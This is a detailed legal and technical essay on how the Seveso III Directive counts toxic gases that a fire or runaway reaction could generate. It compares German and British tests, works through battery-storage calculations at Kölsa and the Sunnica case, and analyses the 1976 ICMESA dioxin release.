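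Suppose a site stores 80 tonnes of bleach with 12.5% available chlorine, together with enough acid to react with all of it. The acid is corrosive, which is not a hazard category in Annex I, so it adds nothing to the count. Bleach of this strength is very toxic to aquatic life and falls in category E1. The lower-tier threshold for E1 is 100 tonnes, so the bleach adds 0.8 to the environmental sum. The site's actual inventory therefore leaves it outside the Directive. But if all the bleach reacted, it would release 10 tonnes of chlorine, which is exactly the lower-tier threshold for chlorine.

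The site's status now depends on how the operator prevents a mix-up. Clear labels, a delivery checklist and a trained supervisor at the filling point are all organisational measures, so under KAS-43 the operator has to count the chlorine and the site is lower tier. The operator could instead fit each tank with a coupling that does not accept the other's hose, and install a sensor that closes the filling valve when it detects the wrong liquid. If these qualify as two independent engineered safeguards, chlorine no longer counts as foreseeable and the site has no duties under the Directive, even though the tanks hold the same chemicals.

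Safeguards do not affect the count for stored substances. An operator with 10 tonnes of chlorine in cylinders is in the lower tier however many valves, detectors and scrubbers protect them. Only the removal procedure in Article 4 can take a stored substance out of the Directive altogether. HSE describes the standard for removal as very high, and no Member State can exclude a substance on its own. Under the German test, by contrast, an operator needs only two good interlocks to avoid counting a generated substance.

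The difference makes sense because a cylinder of chlorine can leak through a hole that nobody predicted, so it can be counted without predicting how an accident would happen. Chlorine from bleach does not exist until somebody or something mixes the two liquids, and if that cannot happen, there is nothing to leak. Counting generated substances regardless of safeguards would require a tonnage for every reaction chemically possible on a site, including many that would never occur there.

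But this also brings likelihood into a system that otherwise depends on hazard, and it makes enforcement harder. If a site relies on two safeguards to stay outside the Directive, no Seveso inspector checks that they still work. Unlike the operator of a covered site, its operator has no duty to tell the authority in advance about significant process changes, and can remove an interlock without telling anybody. KAS-43 reduces the problem by accepting only engineered safeguards, which an authority can at least find on a drawing when it decides on a permit. It is much harder to verify from outside whether a plant follows its own procedures.

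The Directive also leaves unclear how quickly a site must comply when a safeguard disappears. An establishment is "new", and must submit its documents in advance, if modifications to its installations change its "inventory of dangerous substances". If it enters the scope for another reason, the longer deadlines apply. Removing an interlock is certainly a modification, but the Directive does not specify whether the inventory includes a gas that could form but never has. The purpose of the advance deadline suggests that it should, since the operator chooses the change and so knows about it beforehand.

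### Britain's test of judgement

The regulations in Great Britain are the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH). The government's policy was to copy the Directive's wording where it could, so the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) interprets nearly the same words as the German authorities, but its test is much less precise.

HSE tells operators that "reasonable to foresee" is a concept in British law that covers a range of possibilities and has no fixed level of likelihood. It means something an average person believes could or might happen. HSE expects operators to consider which loss-of-control scenarios are possible, then decide which are reasonable to foresee. Its guide to the regulations, L111, gives examples of process and storage scenarios. Operators can start from risk assessments they have already produced under other safety laws and can ask the regulator for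 a view, but they remain responsible.

HSE also gives the example of a site that holds large quantities of two substances that would produce a noxious gas if mixed. The operator should consider how close together they are and how they are stored, for instance in large single volumes or many small packages. A thousand small drums of bleach are much less likely to mix all at once with a comparable quantity of acid than bleach and acid in two bulk tanks with a shared filling point. Unlike the German commission, HSE does not say how many safeguards are enough, and its answers do not rule out organisational safeguards.

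Operators in Britain may weigh a scenario's magnitude and potential effects as well as its probability. This makes more sense as a rule about how much doubt to tolerate than as an account of foreseeability, because worse consequences do not make an accident easier to predict. An operator might reasonably dismiss a remote chance of a small release but count an equally remote chance of a large one. The German test does not allow for this, since two safeguards are enough whether the runaway would produce just over a threshold quantity or fifty times as much.

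HSE accepts that, under its approach, operators in similar circumstances may reach different conclusions, and it regards this as legitimate rather than inconsistent. That is reasonable for an authority that advises sites one at a time, but it fits less well with a directive that aims at protection "in a consistent and effective manner" throughout the Union. Under the German test, two companies with the same equipment get the same answer more often, although that answer can be wrong for both.

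HSE's position also contains a tension. It explains that generated substances count because the regulations should apply according to the hazard a site is capable of posing. Safeguards make an accident less likely but mostly leave that capability unchanged. If capability were the test, the bleach and acid would count as 10 tonnes of chlorine however the hoses were arranged. In practice, both countries instead consider what could plausibly happen on the site as the operator has built it.

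EU-level guidance offers little help here. The Seveso Expert Group's 2018 answers omit the 2008 explanation of "industrial chemical process", and their part on Article 3 covers only the definition of a dangerous substance. According to a draft of those answers, the European Commission's *Directive 2012/18/EC* (2015), Commission staff deal with purely legal questions separately, without first consulting the Member States. In practice, the national authority's interpretation usually matters most to an operator.

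### Must something dangerous be there already?

After 2012 the clause could apply to businesses not usually thought of as chemical sites. Suppose a warehouse holds 100 tonnes of PVC, a plastic with no classification under Annex I. Burning PVC gives off hydrogen chloride, which falls in category H2 unless it is liquefied. If all the chlorine in the plastic became hydrogen chloride, the fire would release about 58 tonnes of it, more than the lower-tier threshold of 50 tonnes. The warehouse was clearly exempt under Seveso II, but its status under Seveso III depends on whether a fire is a loss of control of storage, and on whether the clause applies to a site that holds no dangerous substances in normal operation.

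The LAI, a working group in which Germany's federal and state authorities coordinate pollution control policy, recommends applying the clause only if dangerous substances are already present in normal operation in quantities above 2% of a threshold. The clause would then not apply to a warehouse that holds only PVC.

The Directive's definitions give the LAI's position some support. The clause covers loss of control "in any installation", and Article 3(8) defines an installation as a technical unit in which dangerous substances are produced, used, handled or stored. Article 3(16) defines storage as the presence of dangerous substances for warehousing or safekeeping. Under these definitions, a building full of plastic is neither an installation nor a place of storage, so no process in it could trigger the clause. The LAI's position is also practical, because it spares authorities from checking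 every furniture depot and plastics recycler for what its stock might release in a fire.

However, the argument from the definition of storage is partly circular, because storage depends on "presence", and presence includes substances that an accident would generate. Someone who thinks the PVC warehouse should count could therefore reply that hydrogen chloride is present there by definition. The definition of an installation is less open to this reply, because it refers to what people do with dangerous substances in the unit. Even so, any quantity would satisfy it, and Article 3(12) does not mention 2%. That figure appears in Note 3 to Annex I, which lets operators ignore small, isolated stocks when they work out their totals. It has no stated connection with what a site might generate.

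The precondition can also treat sites with the same hazard differently. If the 2% refers to the lower-tier threshold, it amounts to one tonne for category H2. A PVC warehouse that also keeps 1.5 tonnes of an H2 pesticide meets the precondition and may then have to count the hydrogen chloride from all its plastic, while a warehouse with the same plastic and no pesticide does not meet it. This resembles the defect that led governments to abandon the list of installations in 1996. Authorities also differ in how they measure small stocks. The Seveso Expert Group applies the 2% in Note 3 to the quantity in one place, while HSE tells operators who keep a substance in many small vessels to work out the total.

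The LAI is probably right that the clause needs some limit, and the Directive's own definition of an installation provides one. The 2% figure is better understood as a convenient way to enforce that limit than as something the Directive requires. It does most harm at a site that processes only harmless raw materials which can react violently to form a toxic product, because the precondition exempts the operator from a hazard that the clause is meant to cover.

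### Must it reach the threshold alone?

A generated substance counts if it would form "in quantities equal to or exceeding the qualifying quantities". This most naturally means that each generated substance must reach a threshold by itself. On that reading, a substance that falls short is not present, so it is left out of the summation rule. KAS-43 instead assumes that generated substances do enter the sum.

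The choice can decide a site's tier. Suppose a factory keeps 25 tonnes of unnamed H2 substances, and a runaway in one of its reactors could form 6 tonnes of chlorine. The stored substances add 25/50 = 0.5 to the lower-tier health sum. The chlorine is below its own threshold of 10 tonnes, so on the natural reading it is left out of the sum and the factory is outside the Directive. If the chlorine is included, it adds 6/10 = 0.6, which brings the total to 1.1 and makes the factory lower tier.

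The German ordinance supports the natural reading more clearly than the English text of the Directive does. In the version that LANUK, the environment agency of North Rhine-Westphalia, publishes, generated substances must arise "und zwar in Mengen" (that is, in quantities) that reach or exceed the thresholds, so the quantity condition applies directly to those substances. This condition also leaves operators with far less to calculate. Almost any fire or failed reaction produces traces of something toxic, but an operator can stop once every estimate is safely below its threshold.

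The English sentence is more ambiguous. The words about quantities come at the end, after both the substances on site and those that an accident would generate, so they could apply to both. But then a stored substance below its threshold would not be present either, which cannot be right, because the summation rule exists to add such substances together. Articles 3(2) and 3(3) also define the tiers by the quantities present, "where applicable using the summation rule". On this view, the reference to qualifying quantities includes the rule for adding them, and generated substances should follow the same rule as stored ones.

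The purpose of the summation rule supports the same conclusion, because letting an operator ignore 9 tonnes of potential chlorine next to 45 tonnes of a stored H2 substance would reopen the gap that Note 4 was meant to close.

Generated substances are nevertheless harder to add than stored ones, because they come from something already in the count. If the site in the bleach example held 72 tonnes instead of 80, the bleach would add 0.72 to the environmental sum. The 9 tonnes of chlorine it could release would add 0.9, since chlorine is also dangerous to aquatic life. The total of 1.62 would put the site in the lower tier. But the site can never hold both, because the bleach has to be used up to make the chlorine. If the two are counted separately, the sum is 0.72 before the accident and 0.9 after it, and the site stays outside the Directive. Note 4 contains no instruction to compare the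 two states, although adding them would count the same chlorine atoms twice.

A similar problem arises when a site has two reactors, each of which could form 6 tonnes of chlorine in a runaway. If the chlorine were stored, the operator would add the two amounts whether or not both tanks could leak on the same day. For generated chlorine, the Directive refers to loss of control "in any installation", which suggests looking at one installation at a time and counting only 6 tonnes for the site. The case for counting 12 tonnes is much stronger if a single event, such as a power cut that stops all the cooling, could set off both reactors.

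## How is the quantity a runaway would produce worked out?

An operator who accepts that a dangerous gas could foreseeably form has to calculate its mass from the materials it would come from and compare that mass with Annex I. KAS-43 contains a one-page method for calculating the mass in fires. Runaway reactions in a chemical plant also need laboratory tests.

### From the stock to the smoke

A fire doesn't create or destroy atoms, so the hydrogen fluoride in smoke can contain no more fluorine than the burning material held. The operator takes the mass of material that could burn and, for each gas, works out how much of that mass is the relevant element. A formation rate gives the fraction of that element that ends up in the gas.

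The last step uses molar masses (the relative weights of atoms and molecules) to convert the mass of the element into the mass of the gas. A carbon atom weighs 12 units and a carbon monoxide molecule 28, so each kilogram of carbon that turns into carbon monoxide produces 28/12 = 2.33 kilograms of gas. The extra weight is oxygen, mostly from the air.

mass of gas = mass burned × share of the element × formation rate × (molar mass of gas ÷ molar mass of element)

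| Gas | Element it needs | Formation rate | Molar mass ratio | Gas per tonne of the element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | Carbon | 0.1 | 28/12 | 233 kg |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Fluorine | 1.0 | 20/19 | 1,053 kg |
| Sulphur dioxide | Sulphur | 1.0 | 64/32 | 2,000 kg |
| Hydrogen cyanide | Nitrogen | 0.01 | 27/14 | 19 kg |

Suppose a warehouse holds 100 tonnes of nylon, a plastic that is about 64% carbon and 12% nitrogen by weight and has no classification under Annex I. If all of it burned, the method would give 64 × 0.1 × 28/12 = 14.9 tonnes of carbon monoxide and 12 × 0.01 × 27/14 = 0.23 tonnes of hydrogen cyanide.

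Carbon monoxide is toxic when inhaled, so it falls in category H2, which has a lower-tier threshold of 50 tonnes. It is also a flammable gas, for which the threshold is 10 tonnes. The nylon would therefore take the warehouse past a threshold because carbon monoxide is flammable, even though the gas would form in a fire. At this rate, 43 tonnes of carbon would produce 10 tonnes of carbon monoxide. About 50 tonnes of polyethylene or 86 tonnes of dry wood contain that much carbon, and a timber yard or furniture depot can easily hold more. Without a precondition like the LAI's, that dangerous substances must already be on site, the method would bring many ordinary warehouses under the Directive.

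### Why the rates are conventions

The formation rate of carbon monoxide varies with a fire's air supply. With plenty of air, burning wood turns well under 1% of its carbon into carbon monoxide. When air is short, as in a closed building, it can turn 10% to 20%. The conventional rate of 0.1 therefore describes a rather smoky fire, though not the worst one. The rate for hydrogen cyanide also depends heavily on the air supply, and on which material contains the nitrogen.

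In a 2017 paper, Fredrik Larsson and colleagues reported burning seven types of commercial lithium-ion battery and measuring the hydrogen fluoride released. The batteries produced between 20 and 200 milligrams for each watt-hour of capacity.

With a fixed rate, operators don't have to predict how much air a possible fire would get, and two operators with the same stock get the same answer. Annex I's thresholds reflect a similar compromise.

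The atoms in the stock still set an upper limit. A rate of 1.0 for hydrogen fluoride is that limit, so no real fire can produce more than the calculated amount from the same material, and most will produce less. The limit for carbon monoxide is ten times the conventional figure, and for hydrogen cyanide a hundred times. If an operator is below a threshold on hydrogen fluoride alone, no fire in that stock could produce enough to reach it. A result that depends on carbon monoxide is less certain, because a fire could produce more than the calculated amount.

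The method also adds up everything a fire would give off from start to finish, whereas Annex I counts the maximum quantity of a stored substance present at any one time. A fire that burns for six hours never has its whole output in the air over the site at once. Counting the total is partly justified, because a leaking chlorine tank also empties over time and the operator has to count all its contents. But the tank could empty within minutes, and a large stack of plastic cannot burn that fast.

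### Runaway reactions

The products of an overheating reactor depend on the temperature the mixture reaches. To estimate that temperature, operators run the reaction on a small scale in a calorimeter, which records the heat released. Dividing the heat released per kilogram by the mixture's specific heat capacity gives the temperature rise if no heat could escape. A mixture that releases 300 kilojoules per kilogram, and needs 2 kilojoules to warm each kilogram by one degree, would heat up by 150 °C. A reactor that normally runs at 80 °C could therefore reach 230 °C if its cooling failed.

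The laboratory then finds out what happens at that temperature by heating a sealed sample until it decomposes and analysing the gases and the residue. If 5% of the sample's mass turned into a toxic gas at 200 °C, an 8-tonne batch could produce 400 kilograms of it. Laboratories have to insulate the sample well, because a few grams lose heat much faster than several tonnes do, and a poorly insulated test makes the mixture look safer than it is. BG RCI's *Sicherheitstechnische Kenngrößen* (2016), a guide from the German chemical industry's accident insurer, covers how to determine and assess safety data of this kind, including how sensitive a substance is to heat.

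The sample should be the worst credible mixture rather than simply a copy of the recipe. Analysts might test a batch with a double dose of one ingredient, or one without the solvent that normally absorbs the heat. Deciding which mistakes are credible takes judgement, so two competent chemists may test different ones and report different tonnages for the same reactor. A fire calculation does not require this judgement because it needs only an inventory and a table of rates.

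### The battery store at Kölsa

The most detailed worked example of the fire method is for a battery store planned next to a substation near Kölsa, a village in Brandenburg, about 500 metres from the nearest homes. A building company asked the engineering consultancy GICON whether the German Major Accidents Ordinance would apply. GICON's opinion, *Fachtechnische Stellungnahme zur Störfallrelevanz einer Lithium-Eisenphosphat-Batteriespeicheranlage am Standort Kölsa* (Woiwode and Brückner, 2025), considers containers made by CATL and JinKO. Both use lithium iron phosphate cells, which are less prone to fire than older lithium-ion types, but the two engineers did not think a fire could be ruled out.

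In thermal runaway, damage or overheating causes a short circuit inside a cell, the cell heats itself, and the heat triggers the same process in neighbouring cells. The fluorine comes from PVDF, a plastic that binds the electrodes together, and from the lithium salt dissolved in the electrolyte. The manufacturers keep the exact recipe secret, so the engineers mostly used maximum proportions. For CATL, they also assumed that batteries made up 65% of the container's 45 tonnes, the top of a 55–65% range.

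| Material in one CATL container | Mass | Hydrogen fluoride | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite and other carbon | 7,970 kg | none | 1,860 kg |
| PVDF | 1,470 kg | 915 kg | 130 kg |
| Electrolyte, including the lithium salt | 5,850 kg | 700 kg | 580 kg |
| Total (rounded) | | 1,610 kg | 2,570 kg |

The PVDF row can be used to check the method. Fluorine makes up 59% of PVDF by weight, so 1,470 kilograms contain about 870 kilograms of fluorine, and 870 × 1.0 × 20/19 gives 915 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride. The phosphorus in the cells adds nothing because, under KAS-43, it burns to phosphorus pentoxide, which has no acute toxicity classification, and the far more toxic phosphine would form only in a fire without oxygen.

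Hydrogen fluoride falls in category H1, with a lower-tier threshold of 5 tonnes, because it is extremely toxic on contact with skin. Its inhalation toxicity alone would put it in H2, where the threshold is 50 tonnes.

The containers would stand in pairs. Woiwode and Brückner assumed that both containers of a pair would burn completely, which gives 3,220 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride and 5,140 kilograms of carbon monoxide. The lower-tier health sum is:

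3,220/5,000 + 5,140/50,000 = 0.644 + 0.103 = 0.75

The physical sum, which counts carbon monoxide as a flammable gas, is 5,140/10,000 = 0.51. Both sums are below 1, so they concluded that the ordinance does not apply. The health sum for a pair of JinKO containers is 0.73.

They added generated substances together, as KAS-43 does, rather than requiring each to reach a threshold alone. The choice makes no difference for two containers, but it would for three:

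| CATL containers burning | Hydrogen fluoride alone | Health sum | Physical sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.49 | 1.03 |

With three CATL containers, the health sum is 4,830/5,000 + 7,710/50,000 = 1.12, and the site would be lower tier. It would take eleven to reach the upper tier. If each generated substance had to reach its threshold by itself, a site with three CATL containers would fall outside the ordinance, because 4.83 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride is just under the limit. Three JinKO containers would bring the site in on either reading, because they would produce 5,025 kilograms of hydrogen fluoride, 25 kilograms over the limit.

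The result at Kölsa therefore depends on whether a fire can spread beyond one pair. The engineers address this in one sentence of the opinion, repeated for each manufacturer, where they say the planned fire walls and distances reasonably exclude such spread. They give no distances, no calculation of the heat reaching the next pair and no results from fire tests. Their five references are three German laws and regulations, the Directive and KAS-43. They limit their conclusion to the conditions they describe, and the design was still provisional at the time.

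The assumption may still be right. A wall and a gap have no moving parts and do not depend on anyone following instructions, so they are closer to an inherently safe design than the interlocks in a chemical plant are. They could plausibly pass the German test of two independent engineered safeguards. But they might not be independent, because a single explosion of gas from the cells could damage the wall and throw burning material across the gap.

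The rest of the calculation is easier to test. JinKO's list of materials gives 5,124 kilograms of solvent per container, split between two chemicals that make up 6.1% and 12.2% of the battery mass. Woiwode and Brückner entered only 315 and 625 kilograms, so they appear to have applied these percentages to the solvent instead of the whole battery. Using the full amount raises carbon monoxide from 1,430 to about 1,900 kilograms per container and the health sum for a pair from 0.73 to 0.75, which does not change the outcome.

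The conventional rates matter more. If the fire turned just under 20% of the carbon into carbon monoxide instead of 10%, the physical sum for two CATL containers would reach 1. That rate is near the top of the measured range, but air could run short inside a steel container, which would raise the rate.

By contrast, the convention overestimates hydrogen fluoride. A JinKO container stores about 5 megawatt-hours, so the calculated 1,675 kilograms per container amounts to 335 milligrams per watt-hour. Larsson's group measured at most 200 milligrams per watt-hour, which would give 1,000 kilograms per container. At that rate, the site would reach the lower tier only if five JinKO containers burned. At the bottom of the measured range, hydrogen fluoride would hardly matter, and carbon monoxide would reach the threshold for flammable gases first, at six or seven containers.

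The calculation includes only containers that could burn together, not every container on the site. A hundred CATL containers burning together would produce 161 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride, eight times the upper-tier threshold. If they are split into pairs that cannot ignite each other, only 3.2 tonnes counts, the amount from one pair. An operator storing hydrogen fluoride itself in a hundred 1.6-tonne tanks would have to add them all together, however far apart they stood.

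Battery site operators therefore have a reason to leave more space between containers, which also makes the worst fire smaller. As with interlocks, the drawback is that no Seveso inspector will return to check whether the operator has filled the gaps with more containers.

### Batteries as articles

Before calculating the quantity, Woiwode and Brückner had to decide whether the batteries themselves counted. They concluded that a battery cell is an article rather than a substance. German chemicals law defines an article as an object whose function depends more on its shape, surface or design than on its chemical composition. Releasing the electrolyte would take strong mechanical force or heat, so in normal operation the site holds no dangerous substances, though the same chemicals would count if they were stored in a drum.

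This makes little practical difference for the stored quantities. If the electrolyte did count, it would most naturally be classed as a flammable liquid in ordinary conditions, with a lower-tier threshold of 5,000 tonnes. At 5.85 tonnes per container, a site would need about 850 containers to reach it. Three or four containers would be enough to reach the threshold for hydrogen fluoride, so whether a site is covered depends almost entirely on the generated-substances clause.

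The article rule can also affect whether the clause applies. If batteries contribute nothing to the inventory, a site that holds only batteries has no dangerous substances in normal operation. It then fails the LAI's precondition, and its operator could skip the calculation even if hundreds of containers stood side by side. Woiwode and Brückner did the calculation anyway. The precondition makes sense for a furniture depot, but for battery storage it would exempt equipment that can, by the authorities' own method, generate several tonnes of one of the most toxic gases in Annex I.

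Someone defending the precondition could reply that a battery container is an installation because the electrolyte is a dangerous substance in use inside the cell, whatever the law calls the cell. This is a reasonable reading of the Directive's purpose, but it is harder to reconcile with the decision to leave the electrolyte out of the stored quantities.

The type of cell matters too. Annex I lists several nickel oxides, as inhalable powder, with an upper-tier threshold of 1 tonne and no lower tier. The cells planned for Kölsa contain no nickel, but older grid batteries often use cells with a cathode of nickel, manganese and cobalt. In such cells, metal oxides can make up as much as half the mass, or more than 14 tonnes in a container of the CATL type. The cathode material is not itself on the list, but if a fire turned 7% of it into the listed nickel oxides as fine dust, one container would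 be enough for the upper tier. The Kölsa calculation does not help here, because it assumes that fires create no dangerous metal oxides, on the ground that the oxides are already in the cells.

In a House of Commons debate on 5 June 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Battery Energy Storage Sites*, 2025), one speaker said that most storage sites now use lithium iron phosphate, which leads to fewer incidents, though they are still dangerous. The speaker also expected other chemistries in the future. A count based on cell chemistry would have to be redone whenever an operator replaced old cells with a new type.

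### The argument over Sunnica

In England, this question has come up mainly in planning cases. For the largest energy projects, planning inspectors known as the Examining Authority hear the evidence and make a recommendation to a government minister, who decides. One of these projects is Sunnica, a solar farm of up to 500 megawatts with battery storage on more than 2,400 acres around Burwell and neighbouring villages in the east of England.

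Opponents argued at the Sunnica examination that the batteries could bring the site under COMAH, the British regulations. A submission by Cox to a later examination, of a different project, makes the same argument. An overheating cell can set off its neighbours, and the batteries then give off hydrogen fluoride and flammable gases such as hydrogen, methane, ethylene and carbon monoxide. COMAH controls toxic and flammable gases, and it also counts what would be present if the operator lost control of a process. Cox therefore argues that whether a battery site is covered should depend on those gases.

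This reading of the law is sound as far as it goes. Article 3(12) includes storage, and thermal runaway is a very clear case of loss of control. The argument holds even if the battery is classed as an article, because the gas it releases is a substance. But the argument does not settle how many containers the operator should expect to fail together, and that number decided the outcome at Kölsa.

Cox also objects to calling these events fires, because the reaction needs no oxygen to spread. If he is right, the fire method may miss part of the hazard. It counts carbon monoxide as the only flammable gas, since a fire would burn the hydrogen, methane and ethylene. If the gas escaped without catching fire, those gases would also remain and count towards the physical sum.

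The solvent gives a rough idea of how much flammable gas could form. Two JinKO containers hold 10.2 tonnes of solvent, slightly more than the 10-tonne threshold for flammable gases. The amount of flammable gas from the solvent should be lower, because some of the solvent would come out as carbon dioxide, which does not burn, and some would remain liquid or escape as vapour. The amount is still close enough to the threshold that an operator should check the case of escaping gas as well as a fire.

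The objectors mainly criticised HSE, which has not brought grid batteries under COMAH as a class. It leaves each operator to judge whether its site is covered, as it does for other kinds of site. This suits a chemical company with its own safety engineers better than a developer that may not yet have chosen a battery supplier.

The developer, Sunnica Limited, included the batteries in its application for an electricity scheme and proposed to manage the fire risk with a safety management plan. Such a plan can reduce the chance and size of a fire, but it cannot replace the count of dangerous substances.

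The government approved the project on 12 July 2024, according to its official record, *Sunnica Energy Farm* (2024). The Examining Authority had recommended against approval. The Secretary of State found that the public benefits outweighed the harm, according to *Secretary of State grants Sunnica Solar Farm DCO* by Landmark Chambers, the barristers' chambers whose members represented the developer. When the MP Nick Timothy later raised the project on behalf of a constituent, the energy minister, Shanks (2025), referred him to the published decision letter and the Examining Authority's report.

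Planning consent does not settle whether COMAH applies. A minister weighs a project's benefits against its harms, but COMAH applies automatically once the quantities of dangerous substances reach a threshold. The operator of Sunnica will therefore have to work out whether it applies before the batteries arrive. There is still time, since construction had not begun when Cambridgeshire County Council's *Sunnica Energy Farm* reported a change to the project's cable route, following a consultation that ended in January 2026.

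### Guidance since 2024

British authorities have published several documents on preventing battery fires. In April 2024 the government published *Health and safety in grid scale electrical energy storage systems* (Fletcher and O'Brien, 2024), guidance that the consultancy Frazer-Nash produced with help from the energy ministry, storage companies and a fire service. In October 2025 the National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC) issued a policy statement with recommendations to government. It then published *Grid scale energy storage system planning* (NFCC, 2025), which replaced its 2023 guidance.

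Fire services have good reasons to care about spacing that are unrelated to Seveso. The speaker in the Commons debate said it is usually better to stop a battery fire from spreading than to try to put it out. If so, the assumption that a fire stays within two containers also depends on whether firefighters can reach and cool the others.

The European Commission's 2025 report left the thresholds unchanged, and the Seveso Expert Group is the obvious body to settle how batteries count. *EU Activity Seveso*, from EPSC, an industry body that attends the group's meetings, lists one in Mons in April 2024 and another in Warsaw in February 2025, with the Warsaw minutes to follow "soon". I found no published answer from the group on lithium-ion storage.

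In the meantime, a German operator can apply the rates in KAS-43, as the engineers did at Kölsa, while a British operator has no official rates to use.

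## Does the clause catch the accidents it was written for?

The engineers at Kölsa had to estimate what a possible fire would produce, but investigators of past accidents have worked out what formed and roughly how much. Their figures let us check whether the clause would have brought a site under the Directive, and whether its ordinary stock would have done so anyway.

### The ICMESA plant in 1976

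ICMESA belonged to Givaudan, a Swiss company in the Hoffmann-La Roche group. Its plant in Meda, on the boundary with Seveso, made 2,4,5-trichlorophenol, an ingredient of disinfectants and herbicides. On the afternoon of Friday 9 July 1976, workers loaded a reactor with 2,000 kilograms of tetrachlorobenzene, 1,100 of caustic soda, 3,235 of ethylene glycol and 609 of xylene, according to Cardillo's *ICMESA di Seveso, la cronaca e le cause dell'incidente*. The caustic soda replaces one chlorine atom on each tetrachlorobenzene molecule, producing the sodium salt of trichlorophenol. The glycol is the solvent, and the xylene helps carry off water. At the end of a normal batch, the operators distilled off the glycol and cooled the rest to 50 °C.

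That weekend the operators stopped early, at about five on Saturday morning, with only 15% of the glycol removed. They shut off the steam and then the stirrer, and left without cooling the mixture, which was at 158 °C. Other parts of the site had already closed down, so the turbine that supplied the steam had little load and its exhaust had reached about 300 °C instead of the usual 190 °C. On the most widely accepted account, the hot upper wall of the reactor then warmed the top few centimetres of the unstirred liquid until slow reactions started there. These heated the mixture to about 230 °C, where it decomposed violently.

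At 12:37, a safety disc on a reactor at the Icmesa plant burst, and vapour escaped through a roof vent for about twenty minutes, according to HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*. The disc was set at 3.5 bar to protect the reactor from the compressed air that moved the ingredients. A lower setting would have vented the reactor at a less dangerous temperature. The plant had no device to catch or destroy what came out, although the disc's manufacturer had recommended a second vessel for toxic material. HSE attributes no human deaths to the dioxin in the vapour, but many people fell ill, and about 200 children developed chloracne, a skin disease.

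Dioxin forms when two molecules of the trichlorophenol salt join together. At the normal temperature, only traces form. Jörg Sambeth, a former technical director of Givaudan, later estimated that the process made about 100 grams of dioxin for every 40 tonnes of trichlorophenol, or roughly 5 grams a batch. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* explains that the heat of the runaway produced the rest. In normal operation, the plant therefore held far less than the kilogram at which dioxins now put a site in the upper tier, so the dioxin could have been counted only under the generated-substances clause.

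### What the company could have foreseen

Trichlorophenol reactions had run away before, at Monsanto's plant in Nitro, West Virginia, in 1949, at BASF in Ludwigshafen in 1953, at Philips-Duphar in Amsterdam in 1963 and at Coalite in Derbyshire in 1968. In 1971 a paper in *Nature* explained the Coalite explosion. Sambeth read it, concluded that the ICMESA reactor was dangerous, and wrote to the plant's management that the temperature should never exceed 170 °C. By his account, it had already passed that limit two or three times, and each time the operators had brought it down with cold water.

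The contamination of trichlorophenol products was also public knowledge. Leoci, Nebbia and Notarnicola (1977), in *Industria e ambiente Il caso Seveso*, linked the accident to the dioxin in herbicides sprayed in Vietnam and to the scandal over hexachlorophene, a disinfectant made from trichlorophenol. Yet Cardillo reports that Sambeth also wrote that the company did no research while developing the process, not even a literature search, so its managers did not know about the earlier accidents.

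The company therefore had access to the two facts that matter most for the clause: trichlorophenol mixtures can run away, and a runaway makes dioxin. It did not know how a reactor at 158 °C could reach 230 °C by itself. According to *Leakage of toxic substances at a chemical plant*, an entry in a Japanese database of industrial failures, neither the researchers nor the factory's managers understood the runaway reaction correctly.

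Laboratory work after the accident shows how hard the missing step was to find. An instrument from 1970 detected no heat from the mixture below 230 °C. More sensitive tests found a weak reaction starting at 180 °C. In Hoffmann-La Roche's calorimeter, with no heat able to escape, the mixture warmed by only about 2 °C a day starting at 160 °C. Givaudan's tests suggested that it had to start at 185–190 °C to warm by 20 °C in seven or eight hours, about how long the reactor stood before the disc burst. This is the main evidence for the hot-wall account, since the bulk of the liquid was almost 30 °C too cold to warm that fast. In 2002 the chemist Jean-Louis Gustin argued instead that leftover caustic soda reacts with the glycol itself, so the mixture was unstable even without a hot wall.

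The designers had built in a safeguard by heating the reactor with steam at 12 bar, which condenses at about 190 °C, so in theory the steam could not bring the mixture to 230 °C. This resembles the inherently safe design that KAS-43 accepts as sufficient by itself. An ICMESA engineer who applied the German test in good faith in 1975 could have concluded that a runaway, and therefore the dioxin, was not foreseeable. He would have been wrong about both temperatures, because the steam could be much hotter than its condensation point and the first reaction started at 180 °C.

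KAS-43 gives less protection when an operator has wrong data than when it has no data. The looser British test would probably have worked better here, because an ordinary competent chemist who knew about four runaways in similar plants would have expected that a fifth was possible, whatever the calculated safety margin.

### Was it more than a kilogram?

Published estimates of the dioxin released differ by a factor of more than sixty. The authorities used soil contamination to estimate between 450 grams and 3 kilograms, according to EBSCO's *Italian Factory Explosion Releases Dioxin*. A University of Pavia study, *2,3,7,8-tetrachlorodibenzo-p-dioxin (TCDD) persistence in the Seveso (Milan, Italy) soil*, estimated that Zone A, the most contaminated area, contained at least 1.2 kilograms shortly after the accident. The European Food Safety Authority's opinion *Risk for animal and human health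 related to the presence of dioxins* gives a figure of up to 30 kilograms.

The soil farther out held too little dioxin to explain the gap between 1.2 and 30 kilograms. Zone B covered 200 hectares with at most 50 micrograms per square metre, so it held at most 100 grams. Zone R covered 1,400 hectares with less than 5 micrograms per square metre, so it held less than 70 grams. If the highest estimate is right, most of the dioxin must have broken down, evaporated or drifted away before anyone measured it. Some of that certainly happened. The Pavia study found that 23% of the dioxin in Zone A lay on vegetation, where sunlight could destroy it and some could evaporate before the autumn rains washed off the rest.

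The clause counts all the dioxin that forms, but these figures cover only what escaped. By one account, about three tonnes of liquid left the reactor, so roughly half the charge stayed behind with its share of the dioxin. Even the lowest estimate, 450 grams released, could therefore mean that nearly a kilogram formed.

On most of the published figures, the clause would have covered the plant and put it in the upper tier, because the European Union has set no lower-tier threshold for dioxins. Estimating the quantity in advance would have been harder. If all 2,000 kilograms of tetrachlorobenzene had ended up as dioxin, the batch could have made about 1,490 kilograms. The one-kilogram threshold is less than 0.07% of that, and no chemist could have predicted so small a yield accurately enough to choose between half a kilogram and five. An operator who accepted that a runaway was foreseeable would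 therefore have had no sound basis for claiming to stay under the threshold, so whether the clause applied would have depended on whether a runaway was foreseeable.

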